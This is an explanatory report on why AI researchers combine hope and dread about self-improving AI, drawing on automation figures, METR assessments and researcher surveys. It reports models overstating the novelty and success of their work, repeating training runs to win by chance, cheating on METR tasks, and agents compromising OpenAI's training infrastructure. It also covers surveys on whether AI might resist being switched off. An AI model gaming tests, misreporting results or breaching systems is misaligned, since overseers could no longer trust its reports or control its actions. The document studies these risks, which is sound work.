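# Unease among AI researchers about self-improving AI: why hope and dread go together

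## Self-improving AI, and what researchers mean by optimism and dread

Many of the people who build or study the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to keep improving quickly, hope for great benefits from it, and say that it frightens them. Many are most afraid of AI that improves AI. Over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an account of how its AI systems were speeding up its research, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post on the dangers of this speed-up. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. It is unusual for a chief scientist to ask his own industry to slow down.

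### How the loop works

An AI model is a very large program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. To make a better model, researchers think of a change, code it, test it on a small scale, read the results and put whatever worked into the next big training run. Nearly all of this happens on computers, and current models can write code, so a company can hand some of the work to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. The agent writes code and runs experiments that lead to a better model, the company gives that model a larger share of the work, and the cycle repeats. This process, in which AI systems design better AI systems that then do the same work better, is called recursive self-improvement.

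The term "self-improving AI" is a little misleading, since the AI usually improves a different system. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, the later stage of a model's training, on a smaller model called Luna. Its instruction was fairly vague, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

People also disagree about how much automation the term requires. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, a British government introduction to the subject, recursive self-improvement usually means full automation, with no human intervention, and anything less is "AI R&D automation" (R&D stands for research and development). The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for the whole range, from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. Ord's usage avoids arguments about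 exactly when self-improvement began, but it also makes it rather uninformative to say that it has begun, because in this sense it began years ago.

An intelligence explosion is the possible runaway form of recursive self-improvement, in which each round comes faster or gains more than the last. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it as years of advances compressed into months or less. A company could automate much of its research without triggering one.

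Whether the loop runs away depends on how the gain from one round compares with the difficulty of the next. Ord starts from a standard equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly present capability feeds back into further growth. If r is exactly 1, A doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The intervals then shrink so quickly that they add up to a finite time, and in the equation A becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally; something outside the equation would take over before then.

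Ord also points to the time each trip around the loop takes. If every trip takes three months, there are four in a year, and four finite improvements add up to a finite improvement, however large each one is. Growth can therefore become infinite in a finite time only if the trips keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero. But four very large jumps in a year would still be enough to concern someone worried about whether society can keep up.

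Chan and colleagues use a related quantity, the returns to research effort, which also has its tipping point at 1. They cite central estimates by Ho and Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If AI took over all the research, these returns held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But experiments need computing power, a large training run can take three months or more, and some tasks may stay hard to automate for a long time. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these obstacles, but they say that the evidence is mixed and that there is hardly any data on hard-to-automate tasks.

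### From Good's machine to a company target

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good expressed both promise and worry in the same sentence, writing that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scribner (2026) quotes the line in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios.

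For about fifty years, self-improving AI was mostly a subject for theorists, but then small pieces of it appeared in practice. Ord lists a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project in which AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic these networks run on. By July 2025, the question of how far this could go was concrete enough for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, to hold an expert workshop on it, which led to *When AI Builds AI*.

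That autumn OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), its post from that September weekend, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

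Researchers compare their timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a given level. A timeline is often stated as the year by which a person thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. Two people with different timelines may simply have different levels in mind. One common choice is transformative AI, which changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Somebody could expect an automated AI researcher in 2028 and transformative AI much later, since laboratory experiments, factories and regulators do not speed up just because the software does.

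### How far automation had got by late 2026

Coding was the first part of AI research to be automated. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, judged in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that AI had become good enough to automate programming, a major component of AI research. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The figure is lower on a broader measure. According to Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

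In *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to its September post of the same main title, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks that researchers gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, noted that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding for inference (running a finished model). The 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and people presumably delegate what they expect to work. OpenAI had disclosed in the September post that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that agents did very little high-level planning.

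*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after Epoch AI adjusted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and both described their work as more novel and more successful than it was. Newer models that appeared to have memorised the human paper still fell short. The test covers one task and one comparison, and Owen and Bye call the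 results early, but it bears directly on the part of the loop that matters most for an explosion, which is having a new idea and making it work.

Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that they guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses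 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

The two findings are compatible, because an assistant that takes over enough of the routine work can double a team's speed without being able to replace anyone on it. People disagree about what a doubling leads to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning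 threshold. Critics whom Scribner cites see mainly the automation of coding, and no sign of impending doom. Others distrust Anthropic. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026), Stokel-Walker observed that the company's June call for the option of a pause came days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

### Optimism about pace, outcome and steering

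When someone calls an AI researcher an optimist, it is often unclear what the researcher is optimistic about. Trend-based optimism is the expectation that AI capability will keep rising fast, based on past trends such as the growing length of the tks AI can finish. A researcher can expect this without welcoming it, as an epidemiologist can expect a virus to spread quickly. Optimism about outcomes is the belief that AI development will turn out well for people. Optimism about steering is the belief that people can decide where the technology goes and stop it if they have to.

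Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, is among those most confident that AI is advancing quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he found METR's doubling unsurprising and thought full self-improvement might be less than a year away. If it came that quickly, he expected it to go badly and probably kill everyone. But he also wrote that the labs could choose to stop, or that others could stop them, so he had not given up on influencing the outcome.

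In September 2026, OpenAI was sure about the pace of progress and hopeful about the outcome if the work was done responsibly. It hoped for cheaper intelligence for people everywhere and automated researchers who could also help with safety. But it wrote that it did "not yet know how" to get safely all the way to full self-improvement with aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people intend.

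Steering AI has a technical part, which is alignment, and a political part. People can despair of the political part for reasons that have little to do with machines. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because some competitor would always refuse. A researcher who expects slow progress, on the other hand, may feel fairly relaxed about steering, since there would be time to notice and correct mistakes.

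It is uncomfortable to be confident that AI will advance quickly but doubtful that people can steer it. Ord's reason for concern is that self-improvement would probably speed up the things that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research and public understanding. For someone who accepts this, an impressive result at work also means less time to prepare. Clark is the best-known example of someone who voices both technological optimism and fear, including in a 2025 talk.

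### Fear, anxiety and dread

Unease is the general word for worry of any strength about where AI is going. Fear, in the narrower sense, is a response to a specific, immediate threat. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. An engineer on duty that day had a specific threat to fear and could do something about it. Anxiety is vaguer, a feeling that something may go wrong when the person cannot say what or when. A researcher who has read about models overstating their results, and who relies on such models every day, has reason to feel it.

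Dread is strong unease about a possible catastrophe that one cannot control and must wait for. The waiting distinguishes it from sudden fright. Someone who believes the March 2028 date, expects a bad outcome and has no say in the matter meets these conditions.

These feelings differ from judgements about risk. One person can lie awake over a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe while another, who thinks catastrophe fairly likely, sleeps well. When Pachocki calls for a slowdown or Mowshowitz predicts disaster, they are stating what they believe, and readers mostly have to infer how they feel about it.

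### Who works near the frontier

Most AI researchers do not build the systems this report discusses. Somebody who trains a model to read X-rays may know no more about the next Claude than anyone who follows the news. The people nearest the frontier are the technical staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Evaluators, who test these models from outside, are close to it too. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and the AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI under control, work in the labs, non-profit groups and universities. The group also includes some academics who helped invent the methods or who follow the labs closely. The author list of the paper by Chan and colleagues is a fair sample of the group. It includes Pachocki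 of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves.

Researchers do not all have access to the same information. Lab employees use models months before the public does, and METR's assessors saw data that they may not describe. Professors usually have to work from what the companies publish. Many lab employees also own shares whose value depends on people believing in the technology, and many safety researchers presumably chose their field because they were already worried.

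## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers have found

Pachocki, Clark and Mowshowitz are well known and chose to speak up, so their statements don't show how common their mixture of hope and worry is among researchers. Several groups have put the same questions to many researchers, including those who never write in public, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another, only about 3% named existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, as their single biggest worry about AI.

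### Optimists who take catastrophe seriously

The 58% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analyses the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 15% of those invited took part. The paper reached a journal only in October 2025, but respondents filled in the questionnaire in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT and long before AI wrote most of the code at a frontier lab.

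Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction).

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. That 48% amounts to about a third of all respondents, or nearly 900 people, and about 56% of everyone who gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

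An answer of 5% may sometimes mean little more than "I can't rule it out", because people who have no idea how likely something is often write down a small round number. But 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more, and the mean was 9%. Grace and colleagues cite other surveys with lower estimates. The median was 2% in a 2019 survey of AI researchers. In a 2022 forecasting exercise that asked only about extinction by 2100, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record.

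AI Impacts also asked respondents to assess a short version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was 20% for a dramatic speed-up in technological progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 10% for AI vastly better than people at every profession by then. Most of these medians had not changed since 2016.

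Timelines, on the other hand, shortened a lot. In 2022, the combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. Over the same period, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, so a closer date doesn't automatically make researchers more pessimistic. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but the larger sample probably doesn't explain the drop, because researchers from the two original venues held very similar views to the rest.

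Respondents also disagreed on whether slowing down would help. When AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a pace slower than the current one and 39% chose a faster one. And 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Presumably some of them still considered their own 5% estimate well-founded.

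### The objection that the questions presuppose the danger

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to them could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that many respondents had analyzed the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction gave no mechanism for it.

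The assumption affects the overall risk. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance if such machines exist, but thinks there is only a 50% chance they ever will, should put the overall risk from them at 2.5%. A headline that gives the 5% without the condition exaggerates that person's view.

But AI Impacts also asked about extinction without the assumption. Each respondent answered one of three differently worded questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% put the chance above 10%, a larger share than for the question Dietterich objected to. So the assumption cannot have produced the worry, although bringing up extinction several times in the questionnaire may have pushed the numbers up.

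There is good evidence, much of it from AI Impacts, that wording affects such answers. Among respondents asked about extinction caused by future AI advances in general, 47% put the probability above 10%. Among those asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, 51% did, even though this event is narrower and so cannot be more probable. That gap is small enough to be chance, but the effect on timelines is too large for that. Half the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second.

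Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that there should be at least one survey on the question. Some critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and worries a great deal about AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe people out.

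AI Impacts paid survey respondents and revealed little about the subject in advance, to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about the risks rated extremely bad outcomes as more likely, so the average estimate would be too high if they were also more likely to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were over-represented, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

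Dietterich's objection is a strong argument against using these numbers to estimate how dangerous AI is, but a weaker one against using them to learn what researchers believe. An optimist who gives extinction a 5% chance without careful analysis may be a poor forecaster, but still believes both that AI is likely to turn out well and that it could cause extinction.

### Interviews about automating AI research

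The most relevant evidence specifically on AI that does AI research comes from interviews conducted in August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. All could stay anonymous, which presumably made it easier for lab employees to speak freely.

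Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify all the other risks. As one of them put it, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen worried that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could understand or control it, which Field and colleagues call adaptation lag. Six worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain lasting power over everyone else, six that people would lose their jobs or their relevance, and three that commercial pressure would override safety. The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, which is hard to reconcile with a count of six.

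They agreed much less about whether and when it would happen. Severin Field, who conducted the interviews, later reported in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026) that 21 interviewees had a clear view of the path, and 12 of these expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. This view was more common inside frontier labs than in universities. Others thought that some breakthrough was still missing, for example in memory, in creativity or in telling good research ideas from bad ones. Sixteen of the 25 at some point voiced doubt that improvements would build on each other in a runaway process, although only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement.

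If 20 of 25 people ranked automated AI research among the gravest risks, and 16 of the 25 doubted that it would lead to an intelligence explosion, at least 11 must have done both. So a researcher can fear automated AI research without being convinced that an explosion will follow. This makes sense because even a moderate speed-up leaves regulators and safety researchers less time to adapt. Field describes two independent disagreements among the interviewees, over whether AI could improve itself far beyond people and over whether the result would be good.

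Twenty-five people are too few to represent the field, and these were not randomly selected. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 157 declined or never replied. They looked for people who had written papers on self-improvement or taken part in related workshops, and found another ten people through recommendations and professional contacts. Some of these contacts came from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewers asked for the names of people who disagreed, but someone who considers the whole subject silly is unlikely to agree to an hour-long interview about it.

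The counts also depend on judgement. Field developed the categories alone, with no second reader to catch mistakes. The AI model Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts, including the chart of how highly each interviewee ranked the risk. The interviewer also brought up automated AI research long before asking how worried the person was about it.

### Why only 3% named existential risk

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London report a survey that avoided suggesting answers to respondents. They invited nearly 100,000 authors of recent AI preprints in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can see the future, and argue that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. In a write-up of the results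 that Tech Brew (2025) quoted, the team complained that researchers' views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

The team added that some of these people lead AI companies, while others are evangelists for the technology or self-proclaimed experts. The team included an open question so that researchers could raise their own concerns: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

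The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. On the whole these researchers were hopeful, and 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks.

The 3.4% somewhat understates how many respondents worried about advanced AI. Answers about alignment and control made up another 4.0%, superintelligent or sentient systems 2.0%, general fears about safety 1.6%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. Including the 3.4%, the total is at most 12%, or less if some answers fell into two categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes that "our survey suggests not", but adds that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because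 a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

Even 12% is far below 20 out of 25, probably in large part because the questions differed. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and considers a flood of AI-made misinformation practically certain could answer all three questions differently without contradiction. Asked for one worry, this researcher may well write "misinformation". Asked by AI Impacts for a probability, they would write 5% and be counted in the 58%. In an interview about automated AI research, they might call such automation one of the most severe risks.

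AI Impacts' own results support this explanation. Its survey asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked only seventh in extreme concern. So the respondents behind the alarming extinction figures had much the same everyday priorities as those in the London survey.

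The samples also differ. Of the London respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The interviewees were mostly people who had worked on self-improving AI or had been inside a frontier lab. O'Donovan and colleagues find more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology and conclude that "distance lends enchantment". But someone who has written an AI preprint does not necessarily work closely with the most advanced models, so the survey does not test this idea well.

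The London survey and the interviews also took place a year apart. The survey closed in July 2024, before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. By the time of the interviews, such models were reaching gold-medal scores in mathematics competitions and lab employees were using AI to write code. Nobody asked the same people the open question again, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the passage of time.

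In the London survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who agreed were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Taking AGI seriously seems to go with both hope and fear, though these are comparisons between groups, and the eager and the worried may be different people.

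In another survey, Bao, Calice and Brossard asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits and grouped them by their pattern of answers. As O'Donovan and colleagues report, the largest group, at 40.9%, was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6% were positive, and 9.5% were sceptical. The ambivalent share is roughly similar to the third of AI Impacts respondents who were optimists with a serious worry. Because the two surveys used quite different questions, this similarity makes it harder to dismiss the mixture of hope and worry as a product of AI Impacts' wording.

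### What lies behind different p(doom) figures

Researchers often reduce the discussion to p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers the risk practically zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind such differences. Two thirds were academics, and about 10% of those invited replied.

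Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and the answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can simply switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Faster progress is mostly good news to someone who thinks there will always be an off switch, but much more worrying to someone who thinks a capable AI might prevent people from using that switch.

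The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that explaining these ideas better would help. But the survey cannot show that learning about them makes people worried, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

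Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still think the people working on the technology should take it seriously.

Respondents also disagreed about how soon anyone should build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon but not at top speed, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Among people in industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible. Three quarters of the safety researchers preferred "eventually, but not soon", though there were only about ten of them.

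Safety specialists estimate a much higher chance of catastrophe than the field as a whole. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, though these attendees were mainly concerned with AI. People come to such a summit because they already think the risk is high, so the figure mostly describes how worried the specialists are. Attendees who expected AGI sooner also tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

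### Timelines in 2026

The most recent large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and skilled forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it arrives in that period, expected it by 2050. People at OpenAI and Anthropic discuss much earlier dates, but definitions of AGI vary so much that the years are hard to compare.

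| Who answered | When | What has to arrive | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers polled by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Other respondents to the same survey | October 2023 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2116 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | 2033 |
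| Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Agreement by most of the panel that affordable AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The two estimates from 2023 are almost seventy years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. That gap is a good reason not to read much into the seventeen-year difference between the safety leaders' estimate and the panel's, because the two groups were estimating different things as well as holding different views.

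Answers about the near future are easier to check. The panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the level the experts expected at the end of the year, more than seven months away.

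Meanwhile, the experts had come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society. Among those who answered both times, the share who thought that by 2040 AI would most likely rank as a technology of the century, like electricity, rose from 38% in the summer of 2025 to 53% nine months later. This scale measures how much a technology changes the world, not whether the change is welcome. In spring 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts still expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

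### Beliefs and concerns, but hardly any emotions

These studies show fairly well what researchers expect and which risks they consider important, but they rarely measure emotion. When AI Impacts asked how much concern a scenario deserved, a respondent could calmly answer "extreme". AI Impacts also asked which pace of progress would make respondents feel most optimistic, but that question was about an imagined future, not their current feelings.

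The London question comes closer because it asks about worry, but the answers show only what people worry about, not how strongly. Someone mildly annoyed by low-quality AI content counts the same as someone who cannot sleep for fear of extinction. The level of worry is reasonably clear only for the 1.4% who wrote that nothing worried them.

Field and colleagues' interview guide included questions about how worried the researcher was about automated AI research compared with other AI risks, and whether the researcher's colleagues talked about it regularly, with the follow-up "Are they worried? Excited?" Field and colleagues sorted the answers by how serious interviewees considered the risk, but did not report how many people were worried, excited or both. The transcripts might have shown this, but the team promised interviewees that it would delete them once the study was complete.

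## How a trend becomes a feeling that the change is close

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what evidence would show that automated AI research was close, and several mentioned a METR chart showing that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months. A research scientist at a frontier lab said that if the chart was right, "then you can put it on a calendar". Having a specific month and year to wait for is probably more unsettling than a general expectation that AI will improve.

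### What the chart measures

The chart plots each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using a success rate of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

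P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, because setting t equal to H gives one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8, so it is not really a separate measurement, as METR pointed out in January 2026. A model that gets better at very long tasks can even have a lower 80% horizon than before, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

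People often misread these numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5 also couldn't do everything a person can do in two hours. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

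The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

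### Five more doublings

The scientist with the calendar wondered when AI would reach a 40-hour horizon, about a working week, and guessed, "Maybe we need another five doublings." Five doublings reach 40 hours from a starting horizon of about an hour and a quarter. GPT-5 was already beyond that and needed only slightly more than four doublings.

How long this takes depends on the doubling time, which was getting shorter. In August 2025, as the interviews began, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. Five doublings would take 35 months at the older pace of about seven months each, ending in the summer of 2028, but 20 months at about four months each, ending in the spring of 2027.

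| Doubling time | Months to 40 hours, starting from 1 hour 15 minutes | Months to 40 hours, starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 35 | 29 |
| 4 months | 20 | 17 |
| 3.6 months | 18 | 15 |

It happened sooner. On November 20, 2026, about fifteen months after the interviews began, METR published new results from tests of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Drawing on a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Counting forward from GPT-5 at that rate puts week-long tasks at almost exactly this date.

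The match is less impressive than it looks, because METR had changed the test in the meantime. The older tasks had become too easy, so METR added much longer and more open-ended ones, and had to estimate how long people would need for them. In May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Individual horizons are also uncertain because agents sometimes cheat, for example by finding a way to pass the test without doing the task. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference equals well over a year of progress.

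The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, the horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so a person can distrust every point on the chart and still arrive at roughly the same date.

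### Why people who expect fast progress are still surprised

Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, has worked in AI for a decade. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier labs, Chan described being "surprised again and again" by the speed of progress, "no matter how often I update my predictions". Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities and still called the recent pace "a shock". Both know the trend well, and if they expected fast progress, it is odd that it keeps surprising them.

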